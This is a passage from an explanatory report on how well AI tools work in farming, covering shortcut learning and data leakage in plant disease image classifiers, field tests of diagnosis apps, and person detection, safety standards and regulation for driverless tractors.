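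The likely reason is that leaves with the same disease were often photographed together, under the same light and against the same backdrop. A model can then score well by recognising the photo session. Cutting out the background does not solve this, because light and focus also affect how the leaf looks. With the background removed, Noyan found that a single measure of the leaf's blur still predicted the label correctly 10% of the time. Random guessing would be right 2.6% of the time, but that comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because the classes differ in size and always naming the largest would also beat 2.6%.

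Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, tried to stop their model relying on backgrounds by adding leaves with blank or random backgrounds to the training images. The model still classified 23.6% of images correctly from backgrounds alone on a 15-class version of PlantVillage. Always naming the largest class would have given about 16%, and the outline of the leaf may have remained visible, so little of the bias may be left. But most published models have not been trained this way, and Molhi and colleagues cite a survey in which 67 of 160 studies used PlantVillage.

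Merging many collections can introduce new clues. If most pictures of one disease come from a single website, a model can identify the disease from the website's style of cropping. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) assembled 109,107 images in 120 classes from mixed sources and found that the borders and framing alone predicted the class correctly 23.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing.

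### Near-copies in the training and test images

Data leakage occurs when information about the test images gets into the training set. Suppose a researcher photographs each leaf five times, shuffles all the pictures and puts 80% of them in the training set. For any test picture, there is a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that the training set contains at least one other picture of the same leaf. The model can then get the answer by recognising the leaf, which it can't do on a farm, where the leaves are new to it.

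Mohanty and colleagues knew about this and kept pictures of the same leaf together, at least for the 41,112 images where they knew which leaf was shown. Others have been less careful. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) describes a model trained on PlantVillage's maize leaves that made one error in 772 images on a random split. Many images in a second public collection, which had looked like an independent test, were near-copies of the training images. The model made no errors on a sample of 800 such copies.

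*Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) gives an idea of how much leakage can raise measured accuracy. It compares the same models on the same photographs, split either by tree or by image. Splitting by image raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points for whole pictures and 9.8 for small patches. The models were identifying species rather than disease, but leakage also raises measured accuracy on photographs of leaves.

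Ahmed and Abbas found 3,233 pairs of duplicate images that crossed the dataset split they had inherited, most of them exact copies. After they removed the duplicates and made a new split, their main model still reached 98.5%. This result is cleaner, but the test images still came from the same sources as the training images, and they make no claim about unseen farms.

Removing copies is not enough when all the pictures from one farm on one day show the same disease. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, examined a Korean dataset that pairs photographs with greenhouse sensor readings, which an earlier study had reported improved diagnosis. Kang showed that a model given only the date and time of each photograph, without the image, matched that study's score. A model given only the sensor readings scored 0.885 out of 1 on a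 random split, but 0.653 when all images sharing a set of readings were kept together in either the training set or the test set.

Papers still differ in whether they keep pictures of the same specimen together when splitting data into training and test sets. *AgroVisNet* (2026) introduces a dataset with five pictures of each specimen and keeps them together. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) splits video frames at random and lists as a limitation that the same lesion may appear in both sets.

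### Tests on leaves from somewhere else

The direct way to measure domain shift is to train a model on one collection of photographs and test it on another. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models on images of 1,366 peach leaves cropped from public photographs. Each leaf was healthy or had one of five kinds of damage, such as bacterial spot or mite damage. They then tested the models on leaves from a commercial orchard in Murcia, Spain.

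About 70% of the public leaves were healthy, so plain accuracy would have hidden failures on the rarer conditions. The study therefore relies mainly on macro F1. For each class, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, with each class counting equally. On a test set of 90 healthy leaves and 10 with bacterial spot, a model that labels every healthy leaf correctly but finds only 4 of the diseased ones has an accuracy of 94%. Its F1 is 0.97 for healthy leaves but 0.57 for bacterial spot, so its macro F1 is 0.77.

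Without retraining, 12 of the 14 models did worse in the orchard, and the average drop was 0.21, about a quarter of the original score. The model that did best on public images fell from 0.849 to 0.548, while one that scored 0.806 on those images scored 0.811 in the orchard, so a grower who chose by the published ranking would have picked the weaker of these two for orchard use.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models by continuing their training on images of about 140 leaves from the orchard. Eleven of the 14 improved, and the best reached a macro F1 of 0.930, up from 0.562. Retraining only the last stage, which turns image features into a label, was rarely enough.

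These numbers are uncertain because the orchard test set had only about 37 leaves. The orchard yielded seven leaves with insect damage, so the score for that class, which is a quarter of the macro F1, rested on one or two test leaves. The orchard also had only four of the six classes, which makes the two scores hard to compare. The fine-tuned models were trained and tested on leaves from the same orchard, some of them cut from the same photograph, so the 0.930 is weak evidence of how well they would work even in a neighbouring orchard.

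Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, used three Bangladeshi collections of rice leaf images, one taken in a studio and two in fields, with 5,419 images in all. The models' average macro F1 fell from 0.719 on the collection they had trained on to 0.436 on a different collection.

After this drop, the models did about as well as random guessing. Paul could only test on classes that both collections shared, which left two classes for four of the six pairings and three for the other two. Guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common classes and 0.33 with three, or 0.44 on average. Training on randomly flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of the images raised the models' average score to 0.506, and removing the backgrounds helped by a similar amount but less consistently. A much larger pretrained model, DINOv2, did no better than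 the small ones.

### General vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Popular chatbots use models of this kind, and an advisory service can use one without collecting thousands of labelled leaf photographs. Several benchmarks test these models on farm questions. *AgMMU* (2025) draws on 116,000 exchanges between the public and agricultural experts, and *AgroBench* (2025) has questions written by agronomists on 682 diseases in 203 crops.

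*SAGE* (2026) reports that leading models still struggle to tell similar diseases apart, and that supplying written descriptions of the symptoms raises accuracy by 16 points on average. Roy, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built on that work in *MACE*, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They removed near-copies, held out one entire image collection for each of ten crops, and gave the model a list of possible diseases to choose from. In one condition the model also received symptom descriptions, and in another it received those plus written descriptions of four labelled cases that resembled the photograph. For comparison, they tried copying the label of the most similar stored image.

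| Share of photographs diagnosed correctly | Same collections | Held-out collections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with symptom descriptions | 42.8% | 50.7% |
| The same, plus four labelled cases | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Label of the most similar image (DINOv2) | 52.5% | 38.2% |

Copying labels was 14 points less accurate on new collections, as expected from domain shift. The language model given symptom descriptions lost no accuracy, probably because written symptoms do not depend on the camera or the backdrop. The pictures in the new collections may also have been easier. Labelled cases helped the model less on these pictures, and when none of the four cases showed the true disease, the model was usually less accurate than with no cases.

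The best result, 57%, is far too low for a farmer to act on without checking. Results varied by crop, from 20% for maize to 78% for mango on the held-out collections. The study shrank the photographs to 512 pixels and tested only two models, so a stronger model with sharper pictures might do better.

### Apps in the field

PlantVillage Nuru is a free phone app from Penn State University and several agricultural research bodies. It works offline and diagnoses two viral diseases of cassava, mosaic disease and brown streak disease, as well as green mite damage. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) compared its diagnoses with those of people in Tanzania, using 170 photographs that ten cassava experts had labelled by consensus. The participants saw each photograph on a projector for 15 seconds. The researchers tested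 the app by pointing a phone at the photographs on a laptop screen.

| | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Extension officers, trained / untrained | 49% / 32% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% |
| Farmers, trained / untrained | 23% / 12% |

The newer version of the app beat extension officers, the advisers who bring research to farmers and whose work it might supplement. But the comparison may favour Nuru. Its developers' institutions ran the study, and experts from the same institute labelled both the training and test images. People also normally inspect a whole plant rather than a slide.

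In a field test on 50 plants, the app correctly diagnosed only 49% of single leaves. Its accuracy was lowest for brown streak disease (21%) and for mild symptoms of any kind (13–37%). When it examined six leaves per plant, it identified 93% of plants with mosaic disease, 73% with brown streak and 93% with mite damage.

Checking more leaves also raises the chance of a false alarm. The app wrongly flagged 10% of leaves without symptoms. If it called a plant diseased whenever it flagged at least one of six leaves, and the errors were independent, it would misdiagnose 47% of healthy plants (1 − 0.9⁶). The study included only five healthy plants and does not give a six-leaf figure for them.

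Few studies show what farmers photograph. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.16 million pictures sent to FarmerChat, an advisory service run by the non-profit Digital Green. Nearly all came from Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An automatic quality check rejected 47% of the images it judged, for faults such as blur or no plant in the frame. Plantix, a commercial diagnosis service, did not even name a crop for 27% of the images passed on to it.

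Digital Green has since trained its own models, and the best of them names the crop correctly 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the existing system. However, a panel of AI models labelled the test photographs instead of plant pathologists. The scores therefore measure agreement with other AI models, which could make the same mistakes as the systems being tested.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

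These studies measured how often the tools were wrong, but none recorded what farmers did with the diagnosis, what they sprayed or how much they harvested. Mohanty and colleagues cite reports of smallholders losing more than half their yield to pests and diseases, but those reports do not show how much a bad diagnosis adds to the loss. The link between these tools' errors and farmers' losses is therefore argued rather than measured, though some of the arguments are strong.

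Missing an infected plant lets the disease spread. Cassava grows from stem cuttings, and farmers control its viral diseases mainly by planting resistant varieties, pulling up infected plants early and taking cuttings from healthy ones. If the app labels an infected plant healthy, the farmer may take cuttings from it and plant the virus again next season. Early removal also depends on recognising mild symptoms, and Nuru did worst on these.

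A wrong diagnosis can lead a farmer to buy the wrong product. In the FarmerChat data, 36% of the problems that Plantix identified were insect pests, 10% were nutrient deficiencies and 9% were viruses, none of which a fungicide treats. Nitrogen deficiency was the most commonly identified problem in both India and Nigeria. A farmer who mistakes it for a disease pays for a useless spray, and the crop still lacks nitrogen.

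False alarms lead farmers to spray healthy crops. In Ethiopia and Nigeria, about 70% of the photographs with a named crop were labelled healthy. If those labels are right, and a system wrongly flags 10% of healthy plants as diseased, then 70 of every 1,000 photographs would lead to unnecessary treatment.

How sure a farmer needs to be of a diagnosis before treating a crop depends on the costs. Treatment pays when p × L > C, where p is the probability of disease, L is the loss that treatment would prevent and C is the cost of treating. If a spray costs $20 an acre and prevents a loss of $200, it is worth using at any probability above 10%. An app that gives only the name of a disease doesn't help much with this calculation, and Plantix gives FarmerChat only "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The calculation also leaves out residues on food and pesticide resistance, because these mostly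 harm other people.

### When the alternative is no adviser

Developers often argue that an imperfect app is better than nothing. *Plant pest surveillance*, a review, notes that most pests and diseases cause symptoms a trained person can recognise, but that farmers in developing countries have access to few such people. Untrained farmers in the Nuru study were right 12% of the time, so even a mediocre app could improve on their judgement.

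The reply is convincing when acting on the diagnosis is cheap and harmless. Suppose 30 of a farmer's 100 cassava plants visibly have brown streak disease, and the app finds 73% of them, or 22. If there are no false alarms and the farmer takes cuttings only from the other 78 plants, about 10% of those plants are visibly diseased instead of 30%. A few false alarms would matter little, since the farmer would still have plenty of plants to cut from. Some infections would still be missed, because not every infected plant has symptoms. Laboratory tests found the brown streak virus in 44 of 75 plants, including 9 that experts had judged clean by eye.

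The case for a diagnosis app is much less convincing when the diagnosis leads to buying pesticide. A farmer without an adviser may spray nothing, which is the right choice if the crop is healthy or short of nitrogen. An app that confidently but wrongly names a fungal disease could leave that farmer worse off. Comparing the app's accuracy with the farmer's does not show whether the app helps, but a trial could, by giving the app to some villages and not others and recording yields and pesticide use in both.

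Another option is to employ more advisers or train them better. In western Kenya, Mrisho and colleagues found that a training course raised extension officers' average score from 35% to 50%. Using the app for two weeks afterwards made no significant difference to the officers' own skill, though they would still have had the app to consult.

### What a sound test needs

A test should include farms that contributed nothing to the training set, as AHDB advises for lameness cameras. At a minimum, all pictures of the same leaf should go in either the training set or the test set, and Kang recommends holding out whole farms or sessions. Noyan advises collecting a separate set of images that matches the intended use, which for a phone app means pictures taken by farmers on cheap phones, including blurred ones.

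The test should also cover a later season. Fine-tuning on local leaves worked well in the Spanish orchard, but a grower needs to know whether the model still works the following year, when the mix of diseases may differ. For diseases that are hard to see, the reference standard should include laboratory tests on at least some of the plants. The test also needs enough healthy plants to measure the rate of false alarms.

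The system should also be able to answer "unknown". A model with 38 labels will assign one of them to any picture, including a leaf with a disease that is not on its list. Digital Green proposes an "unknown" answer for crops when the model's confidence is below a threshold, but has not yet worked out what the threshold should be. The system could also ask for more information. *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark based on real questions to agricultural experts, includes 6,306 conversations in which a model must decide whether to answer or ask a further question.

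A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low makes fewer wrong diagnoses but also withholds some correct ones. Suppose a model diagnoses 600 of 1,000 photographs correctly and 400 wrongly. With a confidence threshold, it might answer only 500 and get 425 right. Wrong diagnoses would fall from 400 to 75, but 175 farmers who would have had a correct diagnosis would get none. An app that answered only the easiest tenth of photographs could have near-perfect accuracy, so test results need to include both the share of photographs answered and the share of answers that were right.

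## Detecting people in front of driverless tractors

A driverless tractor has nobody in the cab, so its sensors have to detect a person in its path early enough for it to stop. A single missed detection can kill someone, whereas a disease app that is often wrong may still help a farmer who has no adviser.

Few farms use driverless tractors yet. John Deere sells a kit of cameras and processors that lets its large tractors till the soil (break it up between crops) without a driver. Jahmy Hindman, the company's technology chief, said about 100 farms were using it (Reichenberger, 2025, *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*). Deere began taking orders in 47 American states in November 2025, according to *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026), a podcast interview from the Deere dealer RDO Equipment. California is one of the three states left out,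 because of its rules on driverless tractors.

PTx, a brand of the machinery maker AGCO, sells a rival kit called OutRun. It first drove grain carts, which carry grain away from a combine harvester. DTN/Progressive Farmer (2025) reported that PTx planned to release a tillage version in autumn 2026. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) covered that version in November.

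### What each sensor adds

John Deere's kit has 16 cameras around the cab roof, which together cover the tractor, the implement and the ground on all sides. According to the company, processors on the tractor take about 100 milliseconds to classify every pixel and determine whether the ground is safe to drive over.

A single camera shows in which direction an object lies but gives only indirect clues to its distance. Two cameras a known distance apart can measure it, because a nearby object appears at slightly different positions in their two images. This shift is called the disparity, and the distance follows from it:

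Z = f·B / d

Stereo cameras measure distance using Z = fB/d, where Z is the distance to the object, f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B is the spacing between them and d is the disparity in pixels. With an illustrative focal length of 1,000 pixels and a spacing of 20 cm, the disparity is 20 pixels for a person 10 m away and 10 pixels for a person 20 m away. A one-pixel error changes the measured distance by about half a metre at 10 m and about 2 m at 20 m, so the measurement is least accurate for distant people, when early warning would be most useful.

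Vibration that turns one camera slightly causes the same kind of error. Deere's first kit, shown in 2022, used six stereo cameras, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor*. Mobility Engineering's *CES 2025* describes how the cameras' rigid design kept them aligned. In the current kit, neighbouring cameras have overlapping views, which improves depth perception, according to OEM Off-Highway.

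Other makers add sensors that do not depend on ordinary images. OutRun uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and Doppler radar, which measures how fast an object is moving, according to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *A Look at AGCO's Autonomous Grain Cart* (2024). Each type of sensor fails in different conditions. The weaknesses in this table come from the international standard for driverless farm machines, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024).

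| Sensor | What it adds | Examples of how it can miss a person |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and shape, which help to tell people from plants | Glare, darkness, clothes the colour of the background |
| Lidar | Distance, even in the dark | The tractor pitches and the beam points at the ground or the sky |
| Radar | Speed of a moving object | A small person reflects too little of the signal |
| Thermal camera | Body heat | The surroundings are as warm as the person |

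Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* describes another combination of sensors, with cameras, radar and bumper bars. A bumper works in dust and darkness, but it detects an obstacle only after the tractor has touched it.

Deere's orchard tractor has seven cameras and three lidar sensors, according to AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits*. The lidar mainly maps the trees for spraying and, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines*, helps the tractor navigate where leaves block satellite signals.

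Deere's tillage software classifies ground as safe or unsafe, so it can stop for a person without recognising them as one. This suits bare soil, which a developer quoted in Power & Motion's *Perception Systems Guide the Path to a Fully Autonomous Tractor* compares to Mars or the moon, because almost anything that sticks up is a reason to stop. However, Hindman said that debris blowing past the cameras causes false alarms that stop the tractors. He said experienced users now lay out their fields so that the machine drives with or against the wind.

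The same approach works poorly in an orchard or a standing crop, where the machine has to push through leaves all day. The software there has to tell a person from a plant, which is much harder.

### Stopping and remote review

To start a Deere tractor, the operator walks about 150 feet away and confirms on a phone. The tractor sounds its horn, flashes its lights and scans for obstacles before it moves. Tyler Zima, who manages tillage products at RDO, told Kramer what happens when it later stops:

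- For dust, it waits and restarts by itself once the air clears.
- For an object it cannot drive over, it sends five pictures to staff at Blue River, Deere's subsidiary, who decide whether it can drive around the object or needs the operator.
- For a person or a vehicle, it stays put until an operator comes back to the field.

Remote review saves the farmer from driving out to check false alarms such as stray branches. It also gives staff a chance to notice a person the software has labelled as an object. But it cannot catch a person the software misses altogether, because the tractor sends pictures only after it has stopped. The alerts and live video on the farmer's phone cannot prevent such a miss either. Zima said the point was that farmers could do other work instead of watching the screen.

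Designers usually divide the area around a driverless tractor into zones. The tractor must stop if a person is in the hazard zone, and it may slow down or sound an alarm if a person is in the wider warning zone. The size of the hazard zone depends on the tractor's stopping distance.

### Stopping distance

A tractor covers some ground before its brakes act and more while it slows down:

s = v·t + v² / (2a)

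Here s is the stopping distance, v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay between a person coming into view and the brakes acting, and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s². The last row uses the OutRun grain cart's top speed of 15 mph, as given in PTx's *outRun harvest with autonomous technology*.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
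|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km/h | 1.7 m | 2.8 m | 4.4 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 7.7 m | 10.5 m |
| 24 km/h (15 mph) | 3.4 m | 11.2 m | 14.6 m |

Suppose tall crop hides a person until the tractor is 5 m away. At 12 km/h, the tractor stops about half a metre short of the person. At 20 km/h, it hits them at about 17 km/h. The highest speed from which it can stop within 5 m is about 13 km/h.

Faster software that cut the delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds would reduce the stopping distance at 20 km/h to 8.3 m, which is still too long. The tractor would have to drive more slowly, brake much harder or detect the person from farther away.

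The position of the cameras also matters. If they are on the cab roof, 3 m behind the tractor's nose, a person 5 m in front of the cameras is only 2 m from the tractor. Even a tractor travelling at 12 km/h would hit that person at about 11 km/h.

The hazard zone has to extend well to each side of the implement as well as ahead of it, because people can walk into the tractor's path while it is stopping. A tractor travelling at 20 km/h takes 3.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking at a normal pace covers more than 4 m in that time.

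### How occlusion and posture affect detection

The best-documented test of person detection on farms is now mostly of historical interest. Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) filmed people in a Florida orange grove and a Pennsylvania apple orchard between 2013 and 2015. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting dataset, which has 76,662 labelled images of people.

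The researchers drove a tractor or a pickup truck at about 5 mph towards people who stood, crouched, walked across the row or worked among the branches. They used mannequins to represent people falling over or lying in the row. For each image, annotators recorded how much of the person was visible. The researchers then tested three existing detection models, two of which led benchmarks for detecting pedestrians in cities, and one model of their own.

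Each score in the table is the share of people the software detected, averaged over several thresholds and several rules for how closely its box must match the person's outline.

| | NREC's own model | Best existing model |
|---|---|---|
| All images except heavy occlusion | 59% | 55% |
| More than 70% of the person visible | 67% | 61% |
| 30–70% visible | 47% | 41% |
| Less than 30% visible | 17% | 7% |
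| Typical postures (standing, crouching, walking) | 63% | 60% |
| Falling, lying down or on a ladder | 41% | 19% |

Both models missed far more people when branches or weeds hid them. Posture also made a large difference, partly because unusual postures were rare in the training images (about one in 17 in the orange grove). More examples would probably help with posture, but they would help less with people who are almost entirely hidden, whom even the annotators often struggled to identify from a single image.

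A working tractor's miss rate could be higher or lower than these figures. Some of the rules for matching the box were strict, so the software may have detected a person and still been scored as missing them. But the thresholds also allowed between one false alarm a second and one every two minutes. A tractor that stopped every two minutes would get little work done, so a farm would need either a higher threshold, which would miss more people, or some way of filtering out the false alarms.

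The cameras on a moving tractor also take successive images, so the model has more than one chance to detect a person. Errors in these images are not independent, since a person behind a branch in one image is usually still behind it in the next. If they were independent, a model that detected 59% of people in single images would detect 99% of them at least once in five images. Collecting five images at the cameras' rate also took about half a second, in which a tractor at 20 km/h travels 3 m.

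The tests also showed domain shift. In the apple orchard, NREC's model scored 61% when trained on images from apple orchards and 43% when trained only on images from orange orchards. Adding city images to the farm images slightly lowered its overall score. Detection models have improved greatly since 2017, so current systems should score much higher on the same images. Even so, a tractor maker cannot assume that software tested on streets will work in orchards.

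### Evidence from later machines

In the kiwifruit thesis mentioned in the first section, Bell tested several ways of detecting people from an orchard robot. The most reliable method used lidar to detect the strong reflection from high-visibility vests. Within 4 m, it detected everyone wearing a vest and raised no false alarms. That works well at walking pace, but a tractor at 12 km/h needs 4.4 m to stop with the braking assumed above. The method also depends on everyone wearing a vest, which a farm can require of its workers but not of a child who wanders in.

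Published information on the tractors now on sale is mostly about productivity. RDO's customers covered 13,000 acres with Deere's system in 2025, using four tractors in spring and seven in autumn. Zima said that in 2024 the machines had stopped for many things they should not have, and that this had since improved a great deal. Neither his account nor Deere's description of the system gives a miss rate.

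A tractor may stop less often because its software has become better at telling dust from obstacles, or simply because Deere has raised the threshold for stopping. Only a test with real targets can show which, and customers cannot tell from the number of hours a tractor runs.

Ordinary farm work is a slow way to gather evidence that a system detects people reliably, because a tractor tilling a field may go weeks without meeting anyone. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one person in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Manufacturers therefore have to stage encounters, usually with dummies, and the result depends on how well the dummies and test conditions represent the people and fields the tractor will encounter.

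### The international standard

ISO 18497:2024 is the main international standard for driverless farm machines. It replaced a single document from 2018 and has four parts:

1. machine design principles and vocabulary
2. obstacle protection systems
3. autonomous operating zones, the areas a machine must not leave
4. methods of verification and principles of validation

The final draft of part 2 lists many reasons why a system may miss a person or detect them too late. Crop, dust, fog or rain may hide the person. Low sun or deep shadow may make the images unreliable. Rough ground can tilt a sensor, vibration can knock it out of alignment, and other programs running on the same processor can delay the result. ISO lists inadequate training or validation of the model as one cause of misclassification. The draft states that "There is no sensing technology that works perfectly in all conditions".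 It recommends that both the manufacturer and the operator know the system's limits, and suggests combining different kinds of sensor.

The draft requires designs to prevent missed detections, late detection, misclassification and location errors, but it sets no numerical limits. Its annex on detection performance is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and does not bind the manufacturer. In part 4, ISO likewise puts test objects and example test procedures in informative annexes. This seems to leave each manufacturer to decide, through its own risk assessment, how many missed detections are acceptable.

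ISO 18497 doesn't set a required detection rate, partly because it covers everything from small weeding robots to combine harvesters, and a single rate would suit few of them. ISO 18497 anticipates more specific standards for particular machines, which would take precedence over it. Until those exist, two manufacturers can both follow ISO 18497 and sell machines that miss people at very different rates.

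Part 2 has one useful rule about thresholds, which is that the design must prevent anyone from adjusting the obstacle system beyond the manufacturer's limits. The operator of a See & Spray machine can accept more missed weeds to make spraying cheaper, but a farmer whose tractor keeps stopping for dust should not be able to make it less sensitive to people.

### Functional safety and trained models

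Functional safety engineering aims to make safety-related control systems fail rarely and fail safely. The main standard for tractors is ISO 25119, which covers a control system from concept through hardware and software design to production and later changes. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they could avoid harm. The rating determines a performance level from a to e, and a higher level requires more reliable parts, more self-checks and stricter software development.

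Bell assessed the risk of a large orchard robot using the similar scale for machinery in general and concluded that the robot needed level d or e, depending on how much contact it had with untrained people. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level e means less than one per ten million.

These levels work well for parts that break. For example, a circuit that controls the brakes may burn out, so engineers can install a second one, compare the two continuously and stop the tractor if they disagree. They can also use test data to estimate how often circuits burn out.

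A trained model can mistake a kneeling person for a clump of straw even when no part is broken. A second computer running the same model on the same image will make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Software standards also rely on engineers writing down what a program must do and testing it against that description. Nobody can write a complete description of what a person looks like in a field, which is why developers train models on examples.

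If misses counted as dangerous failures, level d would allow roughly one miss in a million hours. If someone stands in the tractor's path once every 100 hours, that means missing no more than one person in 10,000. A tester would need about 30,000 staged encounters without a miss to demonstrate that.

Bell's answer was to combine several types of sensor, so that a single cause is less likely to disable them all. If a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But both need a clear line of sight. If tall crop hides the person from both in one encounter in 200, the combined system will miss at least one person in 200, however good each sensor is.

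Carmakers have a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation it is in.

### Defining where a machine may work

Developers of driverless cars routinely define the conditions under which the system should work, known as its operational design domain. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for farm machines. Two of the four researchers work for a subsidiary of the German manufacturer CLAAS.

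The method describes the permitted conditions under four headings: the farm work, the fixed surroundings, the environment (such as weather and dust) and anything that moves. The farm work heading is new, and was added because a farm machine changes its own surroundings. For example, standing wheat can hide a person much better than the stubble a combine leaves behind. The method treats any condition missing from the description as forbidden. The developers then invent realistic scenarios and compare them with the description. When a scenario exposes a gap, they narrow the permitted conditions or improve the machine.

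In their worked example, the researchers start with an imaginary tractor that is allowed to till stubble anywhere in Europe, day or night, as long as it is dry. After considering a scenario with a cow at the edge of an Alpine field at dusk, they exclude slopes steeper than 10%. Another scenario has a walker crossing snow, so they exclude snow and frozen ground. They also exclude visibility below 50 m because of fog, and restrict the tractor to Germany because collecting data across Europe is difficult.

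In a third scenario, a very tall person stands partly hidden behind crop residue. The imaginary software might mistake this person for a tree, so the researchers exclude people 2 m tall or more from its permitted conditions. The example is deliberately simplified, but it shows a limit of the method. A manufacturer can tell farmers not to use a tractor in snow, and the tractor may be able to detect snow and stop. But excluding tall people from the permitted conditions does not keep them out of the field, and software that mistakes them for trees cannot detect that it is outside those conditions.

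The paper's second example, harvesting wheat, has a similar problem. It begins with a rule that people may be in the field only inside machines, but the scenarios include a walker with a dog and a crowd of spectators, and the paper concludes that the system has to allow for people on foot. The paper calls harvesting one of the hardest jobs to automate, because someone may be standing in the crop in front of the machine where no sensor can see them. Deere chose tillage as its first job, which avoids most of that problem because the crop is usually gone.

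Defined conditions are still useful because testers can use them to decide what to test. Felske and colleagues want tests to vary people's skin tone, size, clothing and behaviour, and to go beyond the permitted conditions to see how the machine fails. They also note that farm machines typically work at 20 km/h or less, so they can stop within a short distance. On the assumptions above, that distance is 10.5 m, which is short only if the person is in plain view.

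Australian grain growers and machinery trade bodies published a voluntary code of practice for farms in 2021, and the British Standards Institution published another, BS 8646, in 2023. Both advise farms to assess the risks of each site, decide who is responsible for the machine and plan how to supervise it.

### The German safety body's objections

KAN, the commission that represents German occupational safety interests in standard-setting, adopted a position on driverless farm machines in July 2025. Its main conclusion, published in *Driverless*, is that current assistance systems do not detect people reliably enough to provide the protection that European machinery law requires. KAN also considers the international standards unsatisfactory so far. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which a later section covers, will add to those legal requirements.

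KAN points out that the public can usually walk into a field, so a machine has to detect children and people with disabilities as well as trained workers. It wants test dummies that represent standing, kneeling and lying adults and children in everyday clothes. Such dummies would rule out relying on high-visibility vests and would cover the postures on which the NREC models did worst. KAN also gives technical protection priority over instructions and warning signs, and it wants the tractor's safety system to account for any implement the tractor is pulling.

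KAN did not set a detection rate either. It left the technical details to standards committees and discussions with manufacturers, so that the details can be updated as the technology changes. This is reasonable for the choice of sensor, but a requirement for "sufficiently reliable" detection is hard to test until someone defines it with a number.

Deere has responded to doubts about readiness by expanding slowly. Hindman described the approach to Reichenberger as "crawl-walk-run" and said that general availability was a few years away. The start-up warnings and the rule that an operator must return after the tractor encounters a person also reduce the risk, but only the slow rollout limits how many people a faulty model could endanger.

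KAN acknowledges that removing the driver also has safety benefits, because drivers would breathe less dust, handle fewer pesticides and suffer less vibration. It also attributes at least half of all accidents with manually operated farm machinery to people climbing on or off. Driverless operation would prevent only some of these, because someone still has to drive Deere's tractor between fields, set it up in the cab and return to it after some stops. Human drivers also run people over. Run-overs accounted for nearly a quarter of tractor-related deaths in a 1990s American survey that Pezzementi and colleagues cite.

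A driverless tractor could therefore be safer overall than one with a driver, even if it sometimes fails to detect a person. Testing this would require injury rates per hour of work for both kinds of machine. The shortage of such data has been a central problem in California's dispute over Monarch Tractor's driverless machines.

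## California's dispute over tractors without drivers

California requires an operator at the controls of any farm machine moving under its own power. The rule dates from the 1970s, and manufacturers and farm groups have been trying to change it since 2018. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, has objected that there is too little evidence that driverless tractors are safe around workers. Farm groups reply that the rule stops them from gathering that evidence in California.

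### The operator rule and the first petition

Section 3441(b) of the state's safety rules calls for "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to Agri-Pulse, a farm policy news service, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and to stop drivers jumping off moving machines, which had killed or injured field workers.

Cal/OSHA enforces the rule, but a separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, decides whether to change it. In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked the board to let operators run automated machines from elsewhere, as long as they followed the manufacturer's instructions. The board's *Amended Petition Decision* (2019) reports that Cal/OSHA visited two sites with related technology and found very little data on its safety. The board denied the petition in May 2019.

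### Monarch's variance and petition

Monarch Tractor, a start-up in Livermore, California, made electric tractors that it called "driver optional" and sold them mainly to wineries and dairy farms. In August 2021 Cal/OSHA granted it a five-year experimental variance, which let it depart from a rule while collecting data. That December, Monarch petitioned the board to change the rule for everyone.

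The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* sets out Monarch's plan. A manufacturer would certify that its technology had passed two stages:

1. 500 hours or one year of work with an operator on the tractor
2. another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, with nobody on the tractor but a remote operator on site who received an alert whenever it detected an obstacle

A single close call or accident would stop the technology from advancing. The tractor would also have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet of it.

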